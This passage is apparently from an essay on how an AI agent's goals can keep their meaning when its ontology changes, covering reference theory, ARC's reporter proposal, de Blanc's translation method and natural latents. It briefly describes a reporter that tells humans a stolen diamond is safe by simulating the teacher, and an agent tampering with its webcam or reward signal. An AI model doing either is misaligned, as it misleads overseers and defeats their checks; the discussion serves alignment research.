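ARC's proposal for eliciting latent knowledge requires such an interpretation. Engineers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predicting network has inferred, and reward it for matching a human teacher's answers. In Putnam's terms, the teacher's answers are the theory, the predictor's internal variables are the objects, and the reporter supplies the interpretation. The intended interpretation maps "diamond" to the predictor's variable for diamonds. But training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, and such interpretations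 are easy to find. One of them maps "diamond" to the variable for eggs and reassigns the other words to match.

Engineers could rule out most scrambled dictionaries by asking more questions, which would expose the differences between how eggs and diamonds behave, and by penalising complicated reporters. But one general method could survive both measures. The reporter works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor that makes this answer true. Logicians have had methods for constructing such interpretations since Gödel's proof. If a thief fools both the camera and the teacher, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe, which is true under its own dictionary.

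Its answers match those of a *human simulator*, which just predicts what the teacher would say, and it is not obvious why training would make it build a dictionary as an extra step. But the recipe shows that rewarding honest translation isn't enough, because a translator can be honest with the wrong dictionary. Something besides the teacher's answers has to constrain the translator. Engineers could train the reporter on the judgments of people who have studied the predictor's internal workings, or follow each of the predictor's variables from the point in training where it first forms. Philosophers answering Putnam have looked for similar constraints in the structure of what a word refers to and in the word's history.

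### Lewis on what is eligible to be meant

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, agrees that Putnam's conclusion follows if the only constraint on reference is that our total theory should come true. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in the description already refer to things. If we introduced our whole vocabulary this way at once, no words in the descriptions would already refer to anything. Lewis concludes that there must be a further constraint on reference.

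Putnam replies that any such proposal is "just more theory". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that if someone says causes fix reference, causality becomes one more relation open to interpretation. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make our *account* of it true. The same distinction applies when engineers build an agent. Adding the sentence "'paperclip' refers to paperclips" to the agent's training text gives it one more sentence to interpret, whereas connecting it to a camera and a gripper changes which objects affect its symbols.

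Lewis prefers the constraint that some things are more *eligible* to be meant than others because they match real similarities in nature. The silver things are a more eligible class than the metal things, the green things are less eligible than either, and the grue things are less eligible still, but all of these are far more eligible than a random assortment. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more eligible the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to physics. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making our theory true. Scholars disagree about how important this idea is to Lewis's philosophy as a whole, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends a middle position.

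Eligibility rules out the cherries interpretation and makes grue a poor candidate. It helps less with the rabbit, since Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. For loading an ontology into an agent, eligibility suggests that the agent's symbol for carbon has a more strongly favoured meaning than its symbol for paperclips or persons, which take much longer chains of definitions to define. A physics-only ontology would contain the most eligible properties.

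But Lewis explains which interpretation is correct, and the fact that an interpretation is correct does not make a learner adopt it during training. The designer needs a learner that actually prefers natural classes, and Goodman would ask which language is used to measure the simplicity it prefers. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to answer this mathematically, by giving conditions under which different learners must find the same variables.

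van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, a later paper with the same title, avoids Lewis's division of classes into natural and arbitrary. He thinks the paradox disappears once we consider the people who use the language. I can't seriously doubt that my own word "cat" refers to cats, since I would have to use the word to state the doubt. This may be right about speakers, but designers examining a network are not using its internal language, so for them the question stays open.

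### Gold, water and samples

Saul Kripke and Putnam himself had already developed an account on which a word can keep its reference while people's beliefs about the thing it refers to change. For example, someone first applies "gold" to some samples of metal. The word then covers whatever shares their underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is, and later speakers inherit this reference from earlier ones. Alchemists and modern chemists therefore refer to the same metal, even though they hold very different beliefs about it.

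*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) introduces the view with Putnam's best-known illustration, a planet called Twin Earth. Everything there looks as it does here, but the liquid in the rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Their words still refer to different liquids, because they applied the word to different samples.

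If this is right, a goal about gold doesn't need a locked ontology. Designers would tie the goal to samples of gold instead of a description like AIXI-atomic's, and the agent could freely revise its model of physics. The account also implies that reading or freezing a network isn't enough to fix what its symbols refer to, because the symbols in two identical networks, one trained on each planet, would refer to different liquids.

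The account works less well for paperclips than for gold, because people group paperclips by their shape and use, and there is probably no hidden nature behind them for chemists to discover. Samples can be insufficient even for minerals. The things people called "jade" turned out to be two different minerals, and the samples didn't determine whether the word should cover both. Putnam also admits that these theories assume someone can already single out an object to name it, so they can't explain how words first come to refer to anything.

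### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Donald Davidson doubted that a truly alien ontology was possible. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he assumes that having a conceptual scheme requires having a language, so an alien scheme would be a language we couldn't translate. To call it a scheme, we have to suppose that its sentences could be largely true. But Davidson argues that we can't understand what truth is for a language apart from translating it into one we understand, so the idea of a largely true but wholly untranslatable scheme makes no sense. Translation can partly fail, but only against a background of shared belief, because we can't work out what a speaker means without assuming that most of her beliefs are true.

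This is less help in reading an agent's ontology than it seems, because ARC's worst case is a predictor whose working parts no one would recognise as concepts. Davidson could deny that such a system has concepts, but that would not change how well it predicts or acts.

Davidson's argument has more force against locking an agent's concepts. If interpreters settle meanings and beliefs together, there is often no fact about whether someone has changed a concept or changed her mind. For example, if the agent stops applying "person" to corporations, there may be no fact about whether it has revised its ontology or corrected a mistake. A lock that permits new beliefs but forbids new concepts needs a boundary between the two, and Davidson thinks there isn't one. Designers could still freeze particular variables in a network, but they would have to choose which ones for practical reasons.

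### Whether language models' words refer

Language models make the old question concrete, since a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with paperclips. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) defends the view that such systems can refer, and attributes doubts about this to theories based too closely on human psychology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) quotes a proposal from the book that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The paper objects that this could make a model refer to a famous boxer whenever it prints the name "Muhammad", even when it is telling a different Muhammad his credit score. Putnam had already raised a similar difficulty for human beliefs, since textbooks may be the dominant cause of what most of us believe about electrons.

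Mandelkern and Linzen think that standard theories of reference can account for how a language model's words refer. They imagine Luke, whose only substantial belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke says this, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would say nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so they conclude that the model's isolation from the world doesn't prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the required sense, and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as others do.

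Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model needs an intention to borrow a word's reference and can't have one. Kripke held that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference, because he doesn't intend to. A speaker's intentions also settle whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. A language model, they argue, encodes "bat" as the same vector either way. The vector that enters the network is the same, but later activations depend on the surrounding words, so this doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish the two meanings.

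More recent work takes a middle position. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that models may have a derivative kind of reference, because training turns patterns in people's use of words into stable numerical structure. On this view, referring to Paris involves a range of abilities, such as telling the French city from the one in Texas. Rhee also reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière require a model's internal states to carry information about the world and to have the function of doing so because of how they were selected. Training could perhaps meet that condition, which, unlike a history of word use alone, concerns the parts of the model that a designer would want to find.

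### Whether learning a language brings its ontology

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo calls the idea that learning a language means acquiring its ontology partly correct, but doesn't say which part is correct. The debate about reference helps to separate the parts. An agent may need almost nothing beyond the words themselves to refer to things, just as Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. But an agent that referred to paperclips in this way might make staples instead. Designers need the agent to be able to tell which things are paperclips, and reference alone doesn't provide that ability.

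Models also learn how words relate to one another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites their skill with definitions, paraphrases and summaries as evidence that they have learned a good deal about this side of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply with English*, an imaginary language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. They say a model trained on English* texts with the same statistics as English texts would learn the same weights, so the weights can't contain the meanings.

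English* is another version of Putnam's rearrangement, and Lewis's answer seems to work here. If "cat" applied to cherries and the statistics of the text stayed the same, every other word would have to apply to some equally strange assortment of things, and no community could learn to speak that way. Text that people wrote is therefore evidence about how they divide up the world. If a model also learned from captioned photographs, training on English* would give it different weights from training on English, because captions containing "cat" would appear under pictures of cherries.

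Even so, an agent may not plan with the concepts it talks with. Astronomers say "sunrise" without modelling the sun as moving, and English speakers can know what a witch is without believing in witches. The defensible part of the claim is that a good predictor of human text needs some representation of whatever explains what people write. That is most of what a designer could ask for when loading the concept of a paperclip or a person. It makes restriction harder, because so much of what people write depends on what they believe, fear and trust. It helps little with locking, because people can keep using a word after they abandon the theory behind it. Physicists still use "atom", which comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, although they know atoms can be split.

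## Formal models of an agent whose ontology changes

Designers who want a goal to survive new discoveries can keep the agent's ontology fixed, so that the goal never needs adjusting, or let the ontology change and translate the goal each time. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo leaves open whether an agent with a fixed ontology could still learn properly. De Blanc rejects the fixed option, writing that "an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent".

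The standard ideal agent starts with a fixed set of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation e, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by P(e | h), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis outside the set has probability zero, which these updates can't change, so no evidence can lead the agent to adopt it. AIXI-atomic could not adopt new hypotheses for this reason.

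When such an agent encounters something unexpected, its response depends on how much its hypotheses can express. If they can express only a little, none of them predicts well and the agent shifts its confidence among bad explanations. If they can express almost anything, the agent can keep predicting well, as AIXI-atomic did, but this undermines its goal. Del Rivo's worry about learning therefore applies only when the hypotheses can express little. A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, and its internal categories can drift during training, so its designers would have to add a lock deliberately.

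De Blanc also rejects defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, because the agent might manipulate its own reward signal, much as AIXI would take over its webcam. The remaining option is to translate the goal from the old ontology into the new one.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with *finite state models*. At any moment the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state (rows) given the current state (columns). A single matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading (rows) in each state (columns).

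The agent begins with an old model, T₀ and A₀, and a utility function U that its programmers wrote for the old states. It then comes to prefer a new model, T₁ and A₁, with different states. De Blanc translates between the models with a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The map runs from new to old because U is defined only on old states. The new utility function is U∘φ, in which the value of new state j is the sum of φ(i, j) × U(i) over all old states i. For example, if φ assigns 70% probability to an old state worth 10 and 30% to one worth 0, the new state is worth 7.

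The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc asks that it depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are identical except for their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. To turn this into a procedure, he adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. He then requires that each model be able to simulate the other.

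The agent can predict the result of action x from a state in its new model in two ways. It can apply T₁ˣ directly, or it can translate the state into the old model with φ, predict there with T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. A good pair of maps makes φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

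"Close" here means having a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another, P. It is the sum of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)) over all the outcomes i. If P and Q are the same, the divergence is zero. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is log 2, or one bit. If Q gives zero probability to something that P allows, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc applies the measure to each column of the matrices and adds the results, so the quantity to minimise is

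Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in his paper has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in front of the sensor matrices, so the matrix sizes don't match for multiplication. The terms above follow his explanation in words instead.

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper never explains why it uses this measure, which gives different results when P and Q are swapped. The asymmetry matters less than the reader feared, because the sum includes simulations in both directions and so comes out the same whichever model the agent held first. The measure penalizes a translation most for ruling out something that can happen. But de Blanc doesn't argue for it over the alternatives, and another measure could produce a different φ and so a different goal.

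### The corridor that grows by one cell

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells, perhaps by starting at the left end and needing four moves to reach the right end when its model predicted three.

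A program searched for the best maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they reduce the total. Its runs stopped at several different points. The best φ from ten runs was as follows:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
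| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original U gives 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the rest, so the translated utilities are the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still tries to stand at the right end. De Blanc mentions that someone might also find it tolerable for the agent to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected. The sensor terms exclude this, because new cell 4 gives the reading "in between" and old cell 4 gives "right end", and matching the two would make the divergence infinite.

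New cells 2 and 4 also have clear counterparts. One step left from new cell 2 brings the agent to the left end, and old cell 2 is the only old cell between the ends with this property. The new middle cell has no counterpart, because it is not next to either end, whereas every old cell between the ends was next to one. φ divides it almost equally between two old states.

De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true of the end cells, and fairly true of the old corridor's two inner cells, each of which comes back as itself with a probability of about 0.85. It fits the new corridor's middle cell poorly. By his figures, that cell comes back as itself with a probability of 0.276, less than the probability of its coming back as either neighbour. The old model also predicts movement from the middle cell badly. Moving right from there always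 takes the agent to cell 4, but multiplying out de Blanc's matrices shows that translating into the old model, moving right, and translating back gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50.

### Standing in the second cell

None of this affects an agent that wants to be at the right end. Suppose instead the programmers had told it to stand in the second cell, so that U was (0, 1, 0, 0). The translated utilities are then the second row of the table, (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent will head for new cell 2, but it values the middle cell about half as much.

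Whether this is right depends on why the programmers chose the second cell. If they wanted the agent one step from the left end, only new cell 2 should count, but if they wanted it two steps from the right end, only the middle cell should. In the old corridor both descriptions picked out the same cell, so the programmers never had to choose between them, just as nobody had to decide about carbon-14 before the discovery of neutrons. The translation produces a compromise that fits neither purpose, and it doesn't flag the ambiguity.

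The exact figure can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent must choose between the middle cell for certain and an even chance of new cell 2 or the left end. The certain option is worth 0.503 and the gamble 0.5, so it takes the middle cell. An agent with the mirror-image goal of standing in old cell 3 has translated utilities of (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so it gambles when given the mirror-image choice. Because the corridor is symmetric, this difference comes only from where the search happened to stop.

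De Blanc's requirement that only structure should count has a more troubling consequence. An agent might want a coin in a sealed box to show heads. No sensor can detect the coin, but the agent has a lever that turns it over. If the agent replaces its model with an identical one, a φ that matches heads with heads scores perfectly, and so does one that matches heads with tails, because swapping the two changes no prediction about the lever or the sensors. With the second φ, the agent now wants tails. Putnam's rearrangements of what words refer to were harmless as long as the agent behaved the same under all of them, whereas here the agent acts on a different interpretation from the one the programmers used to write its goal. A sensor that sometimes detected the coin would prevent this, but people often want agents to look after things that are hard to observe.

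De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and he leaves open how to handle continuous quantities or models whose time steps differ in length. He presents it as an invitation to others to do better. One forum reader called the search for such algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because it raised too many unsolved philosophical problems. The corridor example supports this objection to some extent, since a question about what the programmers meant had to be settled by arithmetic. But the example also shows exactly where that question arises, which is where a column of φ divides a new state between several old ones. A purely verbal discussion would probably have missed this, and it is a good point for an agent to stop and ask.

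De Blanc suggests that, in practice, the programmers might describe a family of possible ontologies, write a utility function for one of them, and have the program translate it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete goal. It would be limited to that family, though the family could be much wider than a single ontology. The programmers could also inspect some of the translations before relying on them.

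### Kinds of ontological change

Pärnpuu argues that philosophers and engineers have treated several different problems as one. The thesis sorts them mainly into changes of *granularity*, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, and changes of *context*, where the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings or social meanings change.

Changes of granularity are easiest when there is a *bridge law*, a rule connecting a term in one theory with a term in another. For example, the temperature of a gas corresponds to the average energy of its molecules' motion. An agent told to keep a room at 20 degrees can still do so after it learns about molecules. Each detailed description of the molecules has one temperature, so every column of de Blanc's φ contains a single 1.

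Pärnpuu ranks *multiple realizability* next in difficulty. Different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state. For example, different combinations of genes can give people blue eyes, and human and chimpanzee brains can be in pain in physically different ways, so no simple law equates pain with one physical state. This is less of an obstacle to translating a goal than Pärnpuu suggests, because the agent only needs to translate the new description into the old one, and φ can map any number of new states to the same old state. The difficulty is finding out which physical states are pain. Pärnpuu is right that looking at behaviour would help much more with eye colour than with minds.

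The hardest case is *incommensurability*, a term Pärnpuu takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend held that when one very general theory replaces another, the old concepts may have no logical connection with the new ones, even if both theories fit the same observations. "Mass" in Newton's physics and in Einstein's is a standard example. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would need to understand both theories, and that neither logic nor more data would be enough. This seems too pessimistic about many ordinary goals. At everyday speeds the two theories give almost identical predictions, so an agent that has to move ten kilograms of sand needs only a map that is accurate at those speeds.

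*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a more extreme possibility, in which a faithful translation of human concepts into a system's internal language would be too long to fit in the system. Even then, De Blanc's search would return its best φ, and the only sign of the problem would be a very high total divergence.

For changes of context, Pärnpuu extends the corridor to a grid of four rows and four columns in which the agent can move only left and right. As long as the rows are equally long, it can reach the right-hand edge from any of them. If the top row then turns out to have a fifth cell and the agent is in the second row, it isn't clear whether "the right end" means the end of its own row or the fifth cell of the top row, which it can never reach. Pärnpuu suggests that after such a change the agent could run simulations with the old model and the new one, and keep whichever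 gives it more success at its goal. This rule is risky because an agent that selects its model by how well it expects to do has a reason to prefer models that overstate its success over accurate ones.

In another of the thesis's examples, an agent promotes economic growth by running errands, then learns astronomy and stops because driving one person to work makes no difference to the cosmos. A maximizer wouldn't stop for this reason. Including the rest of the universe in its calculations adds the same amount to the value of every available action, so driving the person to work is still better than doing nothing. Learning astronomy would change its behaviour only if the agent discovered a more valuable action.

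Pärnpuu also discusses *warrantless goals*, which rest on a false belief about causes. Somebody in the Middle Ages who believed that witches cause disease might have built a machine to eradicate witches. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what could justify replacing witches with bacteria in the machine's goal, but De Blanc's criterion might well do so. If the machine's only evidence of witches was illness, bacteria would have the same place in the new model that witches had in the old one, and φ would match them. That would be a lucky result. Each column of φ has to add up to 1, so every new state must count as some mixture of old ones, and the method cannot represent the possibility that the goal referred to nothing real.

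The consequences of a bad translation could vary greatly depending on how it changes the goal. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong, who considers the danger greatest when the new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of random error added, because people would find the change hard to detect. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the agent can't influence anything the new goal depends on. That rating may be optimistic, since an agent that sees a tiny chance that it has some influence has a reason to gather resources in case it does.

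### Goals about which computations are running

In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), the physical part of an agent's ontology can change freely because the goal never refers to it. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, perhaps atoms in one and quantum fields in another, so there is no single set of physical states on which to define a goal. Kosoy and Appel consider giving every hypothesis a map from its own states to a fixed ontology in which the goal makes sense, as de Blanc's φ does. They object that once a hypothesis contains such a map, adding strange laws that use it adds little complexity. For example, a law could double a constant of physics if all the paperclips are red. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would have to take this law seriously, because "paperclip" is now a simple term in its theory of the world.

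They attach value to computations instead. Suppose a complete list gives the output of every program the theory covers. The agent doesn't know which such list is correct, since it can't run all the programs. But the physical world may reveal some of the entries. If a computer has run a program and printed 7, the state of the world excludes every list with a different output for that program. The agent's *loss function*, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends on the correct list and on the set of lists that the physical world doesn't exclude. Roughly, it depends on which computations the universe is running and what results they give.

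An operation called the *bridge transform* uses a physical hypothesis to work out which programs the universe is running. In the simplest case there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The largest difference between these two distributions in the probability of any event is 0.7. By a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, the probability that the universe is not running the program is then at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, that limit would rise to 1. The transform never proves that a program *isn't* running, because a closer look at the world might always reveal traces of it.

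The agent must have "no idea" what the outputs are, because if it assigned a probability to each one, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running. The theory therefore represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions, without choosing among them, which makes it *infra-Bayesian*.

To give such an agent the goal of making diamonds, designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, and write a program that simulates that physics. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Their agent wants as many *gliders* as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A block of cells over some stretch of time counts as real if the physical world determines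 the result of every step of the rule within it. The agent judges its situation by the best block that counts as real, and assumes the worst about everything outside that block.

This would help AIXI-atomic, which did not value diamonds in a world it believed was a simulation. But it also seems too permissive, because a computer running a detailed simulation of carbon would count as containing diamonds. People may more readily accept that a simulation contains minds than that it contains diamonds. Kosoy and Appel think that most of what humans value concerns people and their relationships, and they suggest that a loss function for human values could rest on some theory of people implicit in our brains.

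In a reply to a reader, Kosoy explains that the framework solves the ontology identification problem by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. The framework therefore fixes the terms of the goal but lets the agent's theory of physics change. Part of the original problem remains, because if the designers write their program using the chemistry of 1900, a quantum universe may not run exactly those computations, and the agent could conclude that there are no diamonds. Kosoy and Appel accept that the choice of theory is up to the designers, and that definitions that are equivalent in our universe may differ in others. They leave theories of physics that involve chance as an open problem. Their proofs cover only finite sets, and they had not yet shown how quickly such an agent would learn.

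The framework also restricts which goals an agent can have. Since the transform can't rule out that a program is running, the theory only works for loss functions that never increase when the universe runs more computations. For example, if an agent cares only about its own experience, and its only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room, it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having one, and having one at least as high as having neither. For a less selfish agent, the destruction of everything it cares about is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. Designers therefore couldn't give this agent the goal of minimizing the number of headaches. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the theory, or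 that we should accept its odd consequences. A year later, Kosoy still considered this restriction the strongest objection to the framework.

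## Theorems about when two learners share a concept

De Blanc's search always returns some translation between two models, even when the best one is poor, so it would help to know in advance when two learners must share a concept. Agreement about observations can't guarantee a shared concept, because two learners can make identical predictions and still use different latent variables.

Suppose a robot photographs objects on a conveyor belt. Each object is round or square and red or blue, and the four combinations are equally common. One model explains the photographs with two latent variables, shape and colour. A second model keeps shape but replaces colour with *match*, which is "yes" for red round objects and blue square ones and "no" for the rest. In both models, the two variables are independent and each takes its two values equally often. Shape and match together determine the colour,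 so both models predict the same photographs, however many the robot takes.

Continuous quantities allow even more freedom. Let z₁ and z₂ be the length and thickness of a paperclip, measured from their averages, and suppose they are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A model that generates pictures from w₁ and w₂ can first convert them back to length and thickness, so it can generate the same pictures. On a graph, changing from z to w turns the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle works as well. Statisticians call such latent variables *non-identifiable*. This is an algebraic example of Quine's point about theories with the same observable consequences.

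Neither example shows that a learner will choose the strange variables. But if a learner does choose colour rather than match, it must be because of a preference built into the learner, some further fact about the world, or extra information from the designers, since the photographs alone can't explain the choice.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Del Rivo mentioned natural abstractions as one reason loading an ontology might be easy. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one part of the world matters far away from it. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

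*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes the standard example, a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even slight uncertainty soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The observer can still use the quantities that collisions don't change, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to base their predictions on these, because nothing else about the gas's earlier state helps. The argument depends little on the observers' minds, so it could apply to minds very unlike ours.

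### Mediators and redundant variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when such convergence must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the world. Their models give the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as photographs of one object from opposite sides. Alice explains the photographs with one latent variable and Bob with another. Alice wants to be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

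A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. Formally, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Shape and colour together mediate between the photographs if the only other influences are things like dust on each lens. Wentworth and Lorell assume both agents use mediators. A variable is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. The object's colour is redundant because either photograph shows it. A *natural latent* is a mediator that is also redundant.

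The central result is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. If each could be red or blue, there would be some chance of one being red and the other blue. So R has only one possible value for each value of M.

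If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's is a mediator, so it determines hers. No weaker condition on her variable would guarantee this. Bob might use the first photograph, X₁, as his latent variable, which is a legitimate mediator because X₁ can't vary with anything once it is fixed. For his variable to determine hers, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob might equally have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her variable too, which makes it redundant.

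This proof also shows that "translation" is a weak requirement here. An agent whose latent variable is an entire photograph has no concept of colour in any ordinary sense, but colour still counts as translatable because the photograph determines it. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information but doesn't limit how much computation Alice would need to extract it, so it doesn't rule out the messy mismatches that worry ARC.

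Even so, the theorem is a problem for ontology restriction. Suppose designers want to keep moods out of an agent's ontology but train it on people's letters and diaries. If a week's letters and the same week's diary each reveal the writer's mood, any latent variable that fully explains the connection between them also determines the mood. The designers would have to remove the letters or the diaries, or accept an agent that can't fully explain the connection.

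When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, Alice's latent and Bob's latent determine each other. The two latents therefore carry the same information, but they may divide it into different concepts. For example, the pair (shape, colour) is a natural latent between two photographs of the same object, and so is the pair (shape, match), since each pair determines the other. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the robot should use colour or match.

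Comparing other observations can determine the division. An object's shadow shows its shape but not its colour, so the natural latent between a photograph and the shadow is shape alone. The natural latent between a photograph and a chip of the object's paint is colour alone. No two of these observations have match as their natural latent. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a similar way to find the separate wires and transistors in a summary of an electronic circuit, by looking for parts of the summary that are natural over different physical chunks.

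Which concepts count as natural therefore depends on which parts of the world the agents compare. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, which means that they already share a small part of their ontology.

### Two thousand coin flips

Real observations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits, on a scale where a certain outcome has zero and a fair coin toss has one. With two observables, X₁ and X₂, a mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about a redundant variable. Here ε₁ measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given the mediator, and ε₂ is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

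In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the batches and ε₁ = 0. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches usually have the same one. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

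A rough calculation gives the same figure. The median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to lower the bound to 0.058, which is possible because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is loose but still useful.

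Neither the median nor the bias is an exact natural latent. The median is not a mediator, because after seeing 900 heads in the first batch, Carol would expect about 900 in the second, and she couldn't infer that from "mostly heads" alone. The exact bias is not redundant, because it can't be determined from any finite batch.

### How closely the conditions can hold

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows this with a random bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, the bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, down from 1, but they no longer have an exact natural latent. All four combinations of values are now possible, so if one person sees the original and another sees the copy, they can guarantee matching answers only by giving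 a constant one.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how close a latent variable can come to being natural for two normally distributed observations with correlation ρ. It measures two errors. The first is the shared information that the latent variable fails to explain. The second is how much more the second observation reveals about the latent variable once the first is known. If the latent variable explains all the shared information, the second error approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, at about a fifth of a bit each when the observations are nearly identical.

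This matters less when the observations have a lot in common. With a correlation of 0.99, they share about 2.8 bits of information, and the best compromise has errors of about 0.2 bits. With a correlation of 0.5, they share only 0.21 bits, and the errors are about 0.085 bits, a large part of that information. Two agents can therefore expect to agree well about things that are clear from many different observations, and much less about things that their observations only weakly reveal.

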